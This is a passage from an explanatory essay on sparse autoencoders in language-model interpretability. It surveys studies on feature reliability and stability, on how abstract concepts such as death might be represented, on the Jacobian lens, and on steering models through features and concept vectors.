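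Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the language model intact and prevented parts of the autoencoder from learning properly. In one version the dictionary's directions stayed random, in another the encoder's weights stayed random, and in a third the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. They report these scores for a normal autoencoder and for the restricted ones:

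| Test | Normal | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This version could still learn a good deal despite the restriction on movement. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The high scores therefore don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, but they do show that the usual tests barely detect a severe restriction on what the autoencoder can learn.

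Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

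Real features may be less crowded than these and are certainly less independent, so we can't conclude that dictionaries miss 90% of a language model's features. But a figure like the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet evidently doesn't measure how many of the features are right.

### A different dictionary each time

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, which depend on a "seed". If a model had one true list of features and sparse autoencoders could find it, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations with different seeds and matched their features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

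In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between training runs. The figure was 42% for a smaller dictionary on a Pythia model. Across nine runs on that model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK autoencoders, so the inconsistency is partly due to the method.

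Features that appeared in only one run tended to have worse labels, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its nearest match in the other run was a vague feature for characters inside longer words, so a single run can miss an understandable feature.

The best reply to this objection so far is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and counted how often each feature from one run reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, though the matching was more lenient and the dictionary smaller than in Paulo and Belrose's work. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

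Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio to compensate for unstable features being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Many of the features that vanished between runs therefore concerned spelling rather than meaning.

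Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual directions changed. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). No direction in the first run has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so none of them match under the 0.7 rule, yet both sets cover the same three-dimensional space. The finding would make sense if some concepts take up several dimensions and have no single correct set of axes.

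A feature that reappears with many different seeds deserves more trust than one found in a single run. However, its reappearance does not show that it represents a meaningful concept, since a feature for a punctuation mark could reappear every time.

### Splitting and absorption

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since people also divide a city into districts when they need more detail. But it means the model has no fixed number of features for San Francisco.

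Absorption is more troublesome. Paulo and Belrose mention a case that Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, in which a dictionary has a general feature for words starting with "L" and a specific one for the token "lion". The general feature should be active on "lion" but may not be.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let "starts with L" be the direction (1, 0) and "lion" be (0, 1), and suppose that the word "lion" gives the activation (1, 1). Using both features incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the autoencoder instead tilts its "lion" direction to (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone reproduces the activation with a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. The "starts with L" feature then stays inactive on "lion", although its direction is still correct and every example that activates it fits the label.

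A "cat" feature might be active for nearly all cats but not for Siamese cats, if these have a feature of their own. Someone who checked only the examples that activated the "cat" feature would miss this gap. To find it, they would have to test the feature on each breed in a list of cat breeds.

### Do these features separate concepts better than neurons?

A more direct check is to compare how dictionary features and neurons respond to passages that people have already sorted by concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, EACL 2026) did this with five collections of text, using labels including parts of speech, emotions and news topics.

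One study took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and measured how many were the same for every concept. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in Google's Gemma-2-2B, 18% in a dictionary of about 16,000 features, and lower still in a dictionary of about 65,000.

This measure treats a unit as shared even if it is much more active for one concept than for another, so Fereidouni and colleagues also devised a separability score. For one unit and k concepts, it is

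D = √[ (H(M) − average of H(P)) / log₂ k ]

P is the distribution of the unit's activations for one concept, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy in bits. Suppose a unit's activation is either high or low, and it is high for 90% of sports stories and 10% of business stories. M is then evenly split and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each concept's distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so D = √(1 − 0.47) = 0.73. With shares of 60% and 40%, D would be only 0.17.

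Averaged over all units, the scores for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Text | Original units | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The features did better on every collection, but some of the advantage may come from the scoring. A unit gets the maximum score of 1 whenever all its activations belong to one concept. Sparse autoencoders produce features that are rarely active, and a feature active on only one passage would score 1 whatever it represented.

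The definition of "neuron" matters even more. Fereidouni and colleagues use the word for the entries of a layer's hidden state. These entries, like those of the residual stream, need not mean anything individually. The study therefore supports dictionary features over arbitrary axes, but it does not settle the dispute over the neurons inside the MLP layers.

These scores also depend on the concepts people used to label the text. A feature for sarcasm, for example, might be very consistent but score low when the text is labeled by news topic, because it responds to sarcastic stories on every topic. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation of such scores and proposes one that needs no labels.

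Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether separating concepts better makes it easier to remove one without disturbing the others. When they reduced each activation according to how likely it was to come from the unwanted concept, features gave better results than the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched off whole features or units instead, features did better in only 19 of 40. The features separated concepts well enough to help with the first method, but still mixed them too much for switching one off to remove a concept cleanly.

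### Simple probes are hard to beat

If a dictionary divides activations into the right concepts, a classifier should be easier to train on its features than on the raw activations, especially with few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 tasks, such as recognizing basketball players' names or happy tweets. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared this classifier with ones trained on the raw activations by ordinary methods, including logistic regression.

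When many methods are compared on the test data, one could come out ahead by luck. The researchers therefore chose the method for each task by its performance on a separate validation set, once with the feature probes among the options and once without. In the standard setting, they chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly when these probes were available. Feature probes did not consistently help when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often when the test text differed from the training text.

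An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for features. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison could produce such an advantage. In about 20% of tasks, feature probes that used each feature's highest activation across a whole passage beat ordinary probes that used only the last token. That figure fell to about 9% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole passage.

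*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a simple reason why raw activations should do well. The features come from the activations, so they can't contain more information, and an imperfect reconstruction usually contains less. This removes one of the main practical arguments for using a dictionary to detect a known concept, but it doesn't mean that the features are wrong. Even a correct list of concepts could be a worse starting point for a classifier if it left out details that the task needed. According to Peng and colleagues, negative results of this kind led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

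### Finding the unexpected

Peng and colleagues argue that most of the disappointing results come from tasks in which researchers already knew which concept they wanted. To detect whether a text mentions dogs, for example, researchers can collect examples and train a probe. They can't do this when they don't yet know which concept to look for, as when they want to learn what makes people click on a headline. A dictionary gives them thousands of candidates, and they can check which ones predict clicks.

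This use can still work despite many of the faults described above. A bad label or an unstable feature may waste a researcher's time, but a test on new headlines can expose it. If a feature is missing, researchers miss an idea but don't draw a false conclusion. Peng and colleagues cite two main successes, one of which is by some of the same researchers, so more independent examples would help.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a good example while looking for something else. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it often didn't match the labels in a well-known collection of sentences that people had marked as grammatical or not. Many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote differed from the original label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the single feature matched the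 vote much more often than an ordinary probe did. The feature prompted the researchers to check the labels, though they later found that an ordinary probe could also have led them to the errors.

Listing all of a model's concepts is much less realistic. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often it occurred in the training data. They estimate that finding a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. They also think finding every feature in Sonnet with their method would take far more computing power than training Sonnet did.

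A language model may not give every concept its own feature. Templeton and colleagues note that a model could identify New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. Failing to find a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

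## What does a feature for an abstract idea such as death look like?

A network can build a cat detector from fur, eyes and ears, but death has no shape to detect. People infer it from an obituary, a funeral or a doctor's choice of words, and they often avoid naming it. A feature labeled "death" could therefore represent the idea or respond only to words such as "death" and "died".

### The word or the idea?

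It is hard to tell from ordinary text whether a feature responds to the idea of death or only to words such as "death". Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages are about death, and that 80 of those contain "death", "dead" or "died". Five of the other 900 also contain one of these words, in phrases like "dead battery". A feature that responds only to the words would activate on 80% of the passages about death. Of the 85 passages that activated it, 80 (94%) would be about death, so anyone who read its strongest examples would label it "death".

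A better test uses passages in which the word and the idea come apart:

| Passage | Feature for the word | Feature for the idea |
|---|---|---|
| "He died in March" | active | active |
| "We lost him in March" | inactive | active |
| "Murió en marzo" (Spanish for "He died in March") | inactive | active |
| Mourners lower a coffin into the ground | inactive | active |
| "The battery is dead" | active | inactive |
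| "The deadline is Friday" | possibly active | inactive |

Most of these passages need a matching control. "We lost him in the crowd" would show whether the feature responds to the word "lost" rather than to death. A feature that is active on a burial might represent ceremonies or sadness, so researchers should also try weddings, breakups and deaths that nobody mourns. "Deadline" is a weaker check than "dead battery", because a model may read it as a single token that has little to do with "dead". If the model accepts images, a photograph of a coffin is another test.

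### Death, grief and sadness

Researchers have published little evidence about features for death. Templeton and colleagues closely examined features in Claude 3 Sonnet for abstract ideas such as sadness, secrecy and inner conflict, but none for death.

Templeton and colleagues show five passages that strongly activate a feature for Margaret Thatcher, and two of them report her death. Someone searching for a death feature with the prompt "Margaret Thatcher died today" could find this one and mislabel it. The researchers often avoided such mistakes by using several prompts. They kept the features that were active on all of them and discarded any that were also active on a contrasting set. For death, the first set could be obituaries of very different people, and the second could be profiles of the same people while they were alive.

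The sadness feature comes closest to grief. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet an unfinished text in which John says he wants to be alone right now, ending with "John feels". They then removed active features one at a time to see which ones made "sad" more likely than "happy" as the next word. A feature for needing to be alone and a feature for sadness had the largest effects. The sadness feature passes a version of the funeral test because it was active even though the prompt contains no word for sadness.

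The same prompt also activated a feature for the word "alone" and one for "be" in phrases like "want to be". Both were more active on average than the sadness feature but affected the answer less. Sonnet therefore had separate features for a word and a related idea, and the idea had more effect, though this is only one prompt. The sadness feature is also broader than grief. The passages that activate it include a woman mourning her husband, a crying child and a description of a face with a teardrop.

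Researchers can also build a vector for a chosen concept directly. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) did this for 360 words. They inserted each word into four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations over all tokens and prompts. They also made 32 axes, such as soft–hard, by subtracting the vectors for ten words from the vectors for their opposites and averaging the differences.

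Kozlowski and Boutyline took each word's dot product with each axis and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. In two Llama models, the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8, depending on the axis. The vectors therefore contain information about what people associate with a word, as well as which word it is. But every prompt names the word, so we couldn't tell from a vector for "death" made this way whether the model represents death the same way when a text describes it without using the word.

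### Secrecy, conflict and errors in code

Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well labels fitted, from 0 for a label unrelated to the passage to 3 for one that cleanly described the text that activated the feature. They chose four features with straightforward meanings, because abstract ones are harder to score. The evidence for the secrecy and inner conflict features is mainly example passages and the effects of amplifying the features.

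The examples for secrecy are fairly convincing because they share no obvious word or phrase. Only one of the five passages shown contains the word "secret". The others concern black-ops missions, an anonymous donation, blood that must flow "only in the shadows", and something a person need not tell anyone about. But all five come from the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly, and such a sample can leave out passages about secrecy that don't activate it and unrelated passages that do.

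Code allows stricter tests, because a program either contains an error or doesn't. One feature responded when a variable in a Python program was misspelled as "rihgt". Templeton and colleagues then tried to find a narrower explanation:

- It also responded to similar mistakes in the programming languages C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python.
- It did not respond to spelling mistakes in English prose, so it was not a general detector of typos.
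- It responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so it was not limited to misspelled names.

Like "dead battery" in the test for death, the English typos resemble the examples that activate the feature but do not express the idea. Templeton and colleagues do not claim that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspect that Sonnet has many features for different kinds.

A feature for addition passed an even cleaner test. Programmers can give a function any name, so the researchers defined a function called "bar" in different ways. The feature was active on "bar" when the function added numbers, or only called another function that did, and inactive when it multiplied them. Since the name never changed, the feature must have depended on what the function did. Few words in ordinary language allow such a clean comparison, although "lost" in "We lost him" comes close.

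### What lies near an abstract feature

The features most similar to a given feature can help show what it means. Templeton and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between feature directions. They found a group of features about balancing tradeoffs near the feature for inner conflict, and another group about opposing principles and legal conflict close to the first. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt lay further away, and the groups had no sharp boundaries.

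This arrangement makes sense to a person, but it also shows how much a short label leaves out. "Conflict" could mean a hard choice, a lawsuit or a guilty conscience, and Sonnet has different features for these meanings. "Death" might similarly correspond to separate features for dying, killing, mourning and inheritance, with no single feature for all of them.

Most of the neighbors of a feature for immunology concern diseases, vaccines or parts of the immune system, but a separate group among them concerns legal and social immunity. The features' directions therefore reflect a link between the literal and extended meanings of "immunity" while keeping them apart. If "death" works the same way, its feature might respond weakly to the phrase "dead battery", and a weak response would not prove that the feature represents only the word.

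### Other languages and pictures

A feature that responds to the same idea in several languages can't depend on one spelling. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Russian, Greek, Korean and Vietnamese, and removed any English in parentheses. In every case, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

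That is a strong result, but a famous bridge is easier to recognize across languages than an abstract idea, since many languages use a version of the same name. Not all features transfer this well. Gemma's "living rooms" feature failed on French. Sonnet's features for Python syntax responded somewhat to Java, which is similar, but not to Haskell, which is very different.

Some of Sonnet's abstract features also responded to pictures, even though Templeton and colleagues had trained the dictionary only on text. A feature for backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) was active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry concealing a USB drive. A feature for insecure code was active on pictures of people getting past physical security measures. Only an idea connects these pictures to the code. However, the researchers chose the pictures by hand, so we don't know how often the features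 respond to unrelated ones. They also found that some features were active on many pictures regardless of content, and filtered these out by comparing with an unrelated picture, such as one of the singer Taylor Swift.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied meaning across languages by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three, including features for smallness and for opposites, while other features tracked the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they took from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". So the model could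 combine the same representation of an idea with different languages.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two other models, Llama-3-8B and the multilingual Aya-23-8B. They found features for grammatical concepts, such as plural number and past tense, that were shared across many languages. Ablating only these shared features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for the concepts to nearly chance. Plural number is abstract, but languages usually mark it with particular endings or words. A sentence can refer to death without any such marker, so this result doesn't tell us whether a model would recognize a euphemism for death.

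### Ideas a model can put into words

A model may use an idea that a sentence implies, even if neither the sentence nor the model names it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding such unspoken ideas. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction that tends to make the model produce that token now or later. The paper mostly applies it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

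A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream h at one layer and position, and the output is the residual stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts to get one table J for each layer. The lens then gives every token a score:

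scores = W · norm(J · h)

W is the model's matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores, and "norm" rescales the vector. The direction for a token is its row of W · J. Averaging matters because a direction might raise the score of "death" on one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. The average keeps only the effects that hold across many contexts.

In one example, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At intermediate layers, "spider" was among the lens's highest-scoring tokens, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Getting from "the animal that spins webs" to "spider" is the same kind of inference as recognizing a death from a description of a funeral.

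To check whether the model used "spider" to find the answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant". The swap works out how much of each direction the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest alone. Take these invented directions and an activation with 5 parts "spider", 1 part "ant" and something else in the third dimension:

spider: s = (1, 0, 0)

ant: a = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

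before: 5s + 1a + (0, 0, 2) = (5.6, 0.8, 2)

after: 1s + 5a + (0, 0, 2) = (4, 4, 2)

In the real model, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then worked out the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the swap worked because the direction for "ant" already contained a bit of "6".

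When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" at intermediate layers, alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long", so directions named after English words can also affect Chinese output.

### The part of a concept that can be named

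These directions make up only a small part of how the model represents a concept. Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each concept from prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]", then split it into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically contained 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, while they used one of the two parts to swap its choice for another item. Swapping the lens part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps of equal size in the remainder.

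The remainder may still matter for other tasks. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" was among the top lens tokens. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. A model could therefore use one representation of death to answer questions about it and others to continue a eulogy in the right tone. Testing only one kind of task could be misleading about whether a feature matters.

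Recognizing that a passage is sad and describing what sadness feels like also seem to depend on partly different representations. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position in a band of layers while the model described a person's experience, such as waiting by the phone for dreaded news. The descriptions remained detailed but read more like logs of events and, as graded by a language model, contained much less language about what the experience felt like. In a separate test, even a heavier ablation barely affected the model's ability to classify the sentiment of a text.

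Neither result shows that the model feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens directions with a theory of which information in the brain is available for speech and reasoning, but they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face explainer that tries the method on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't settle the question.

Anyone using the lens to look for death would have to word the prompts carefully, because a prompt that says "don't mention death" could itself make death appear. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to ignore a topic while it copied an unrelated sentence, the topic still sometimes appeared in the lens, though less often than when they told the model to think about it. Without either instruction, it almost never appeared.

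The lens can also miss an idea. It has directions only for single tokens, so it has none for a phrase like "passed away". Little of its output makes sense in the first third of the model's layers, and at some positions in later layers, the highest-scoring tokens don't make sense to the researchers either. Even a clear result is only a list of words. If the model read a story about a family and the lens listed "death", "father" and "son", the list would not show whether the father or the son had died.

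## Does changing a feature change what the model says?

A feature that is active on every description of a funeral may still have no effect on what a language model writes about funerals. Words in the description, such as "coffin" and "mourners", could lead to the same output without the feature. Because the feature and the words appear together, the feature's activations alone can't show whether it affects the output. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing the feature while keeping the prompt the same.

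For each feature they examined most closely, Templeton and colleagues tried to show that the concept is present when the feature is active and that changing the feature changes the model's output in a related way. They chose each label by looking only at what activated the feature, then steered the feature on prompts where it was inactive, so a wrong label could easily have failed the steering test.

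### Where to push, and how hard

The simplest form of steering adds the same multiple of a feature's direction whatever the feature's current strength. A common variant, called clamping, sets the strength to a chosen value c. If the current strength is f, and the direction d has length 1, this means

h ← h + (c − f)d

Researchers choose one or more layers and often make the change at every token position. All later layers then read the altered vector.

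The strength matters because later layers rescale the vector before reading it, so enlarging one part shrinks the rest. Suppose a "bridge" feature never exceeds a strength of 10 in ordinary text, and it is off in an activation vector of length 100. If its direction is at right angles to that vector, and the rescaled result again has length 100, clamping gives:

| Strength of "bridge" | Bridge part after rescaling | Everything else after rescaling |
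|---|---|---|
| 10 (its usual maximum) | 10 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 71 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 99.5 | 10 |

At a strength of 10, the output may look the same, because a small change to the feature can make "bridge" more likely without making it the most likely next word. At 1,000, the model retains very little of the user's question.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering at 14 strengths on two Gemma models. Stronger steering always made the answers follow the user's instructions less well. As strength increased, the amount of the concept in the answers kept rising at later layers, but rose and then fell at earlier ones.

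### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known example of steering, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation. The model then began to describe itself as the bridge.

Anthropic then opened a steered version to the public for 24 hours. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, does not give the multiple used for this version, but reports that the model mentioned the bridge in most of its answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Willison (2024) reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

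The answers fit the feature's label, but strong steering often pulled them off topic, since users had rarely asked about a bridge. The answers also don't show whether the feature represents the bridge in any rich sense or just makes words about it more likely.

Templeton and colleagues' experiments on computer code are harder to explain in that way:

- They clamped the feature for errors in code to three times its maximum while the model read a correct program that added 1 and 2. The model produced an error message claiming that Python can't add two integers.
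- They clamped the same feature to minus five times its maximum on a program with a misspelled variable. The model gave the answer 3, which the program would have printed without the mistake.
- They clamped the feature for addition to five times its maximum on a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

In the last case, 3 is the right answer only if the model adds these two inputs, so a feature that merely favored words related to addition would be unlikely to produce it. In another test, the model rewrote the faulty program with the correct spelling, but Templeton and colleagues warn that this depended on the details of the prompt.

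### Learning a vector for a chosen concept

To steer a model with a dictionary feature, you first have to find one with a suitable label. In *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues instead start with a concept and learn a vector for it. *Science* published a later version in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

Their method uses a Recursive Feature Machine, which learns which directions in activation space help to detect a concept. It follows these steps at each layer:

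1. Collect activations from prompts that people or a model have labeled as involving the concept or not. As few as 64 prompts can be enough.
2. Fit a predictor that gives any activation a score for the concept, based on how close it is to each labeled example.
3. At each example, compute the gradient g, which lists how much the score changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly.
4. Multiply every pair of entries in g to make a table, and average these tables over the examples. Call the result M.
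5. Fit the predictor again, now measuring the distance between activations x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), and repeat.

Suppose there are two dimensions and two examples, with gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first example's table has rows (9, 3) and (3, 1), and the second's has rows (9, −3) and (−3, 1). Their average, M, has rows (9, 0) and (0, 1). In the next round, a difference along the first axis counts three times as much as an equal difference along the second.

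The concept vector is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, which here is (1, 0). The predictor can follow curved boundaries, but steering uses a single direction per layer. Beaglehole and colleagues add a multiple of that direction at every layer and every token position. They also added vectors for two concepts together, which produced, for example, dishonest answers in Shakespearean English.

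The version in *Science* covers 512 concepts in five classes, listed by MIT News as fears, experts, moods, locations and personas. The concepts include a fear of buttons and the persona of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. Beaglehole and colleagues tested language models, reasoning models and models that also accept images, and found that concept vectors transferred between languages. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* mentions successful steering in Chinese and Hindi. Newer and larger models were often easier to steer. ScienceBlog reports that in the version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, the method worked for roughly 80% of the concepts.

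These results are strong evidence that steering works for more than a few features. But the researchers chose the concepts, and the method searches for a direction for any concept they choose. A direction that makes a model write like someone afraid of buttons may combine several things, such as anxiety, clothing and first-person narration. Steering with it successfully doesn't show that the model already had a separate feature for that fear.

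### Asking works better

A user can also get a model to talk about a bridge by asking it to. Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and other methods on 500 concepts, taken from the labels of existing sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions, using five to choose the best steering strength and the other five to score the result.

Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

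score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge would score 0 if it ignored the question.

Wu and colleagues tested several ways of finding a direction for a concept. "Difference in means" subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. ReFT-r1, which they introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. The table shows how well each method detected concepts, measured by AUC, and how well it steered the model. For prompting, a language model judged whether the concept was present to test detection, and wrote a prompt asking for the concept to test steering.

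| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An answer scores at least 1 unless one of its three ratings is zero. Answers steered with autoencoder features averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of them got a zero on one or more ratings. This result is closer to what a user could expect from a feature picked by its label than Golden Gate Claude, a striking demonstration that used one well-chosen feature.

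One simple method, the linear probe, steered worse than the autoencoder features, even though it was among the best detectors. One reason may be that the weights that best detect a concept also have to cancel out overlapping concepts. In the invented dictionary with "cat" at (1, 0) and "indoors" at (0.6, 0.8), the weights for reading "cat" were (1, −0.75). Adding that vector to an activation would add about 1.56 of "cat" and remove about 0.94 of "indoors".

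Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the autoencoders' low scores. Their automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract meanings. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) answer the study partly on these grounds. When they used labeled examples to select and label features, steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training a small number of extra weights. LoRA averaged 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' results, so this is a large improvement, though still well below prompting. However, this approach requires labeled examples of the concept, and avoiding that requirement is one of the main attractions of a dictionary.

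*AxBench* did not test Recursive Feature Machines, so its results don't contradict those in *Science*. But they give less support to the idea that larger models are easier to steer. Prompting worked much better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, while difference in means and ReFT-r1 did not improve consistently.

### What a feature detects and what it does

Even a feature with an accurate label can have a weak or unexpected effect on the model's output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a feature has the same effect each time, using three kinds of sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12.

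For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, ran the model with and without the feature, and recorded the change in the model's score for every possible next token. They treated each context's list of changes as a vector. The vectors for a feature would point the same way if removing it had the same effect in every context, and would be nearly at right angles to each other if removing it changed the scores of different tokens in each context.

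Hoang and colleagues expected the effect of changing a feature to depend on the feature's role. They call a feature "value-like" if it is tied to a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. They call it "pointer-like" if it supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

Hoang and colleagues took the value-like features from a test in which researchers try to change the country a model gives for a city without changing other facts, such as its language. Of the 10,632 features with enough data to analyze across the three autoencoders, only 25, or 0.2%, had one stable effect. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the autoencoder, had effects with a simpler structure that usually spanned several directions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that a feature's effect could vary between sentences. For example, removing a feature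 for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" in another.

The pointer-like features came mostly from tasks that the model could solve only by using the prompt. In one task, the model had to find an earlier sequence of random words and copy the word that followed it. Of 239 selections, 80 had effects that the method could classify, and 74 of those were diffuse. If a feature helps the model copy whatever word comes next, removing it should affect the score of "apple" in one prompt and the score of "car" in another.

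In a task where the model had to learn from the prompt which label belonged to which words, ablating nine of these features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Features can therefore be essential to a task even when they have no fixed effect on the output.

Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same direction at layer 12, but the effect varies because later layers process the change differently depending on the rest of the prompt. Someone who knows what activates a feature still has to measure the effect of changing it in more than one context.

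The 0.2% figure has some major caveats. More than half of the value-like features with enough data fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues looked for, and all the results come from one layer of one fairly small model. They also removed features at their natural strength. Raising a feature to ten times its maximum might have a more consistent effect, because the added vector could overwhelm differences between prompts. Golden Gate Claude's repeated mentions of the bridge suggest this.

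### What a successful intervention proves

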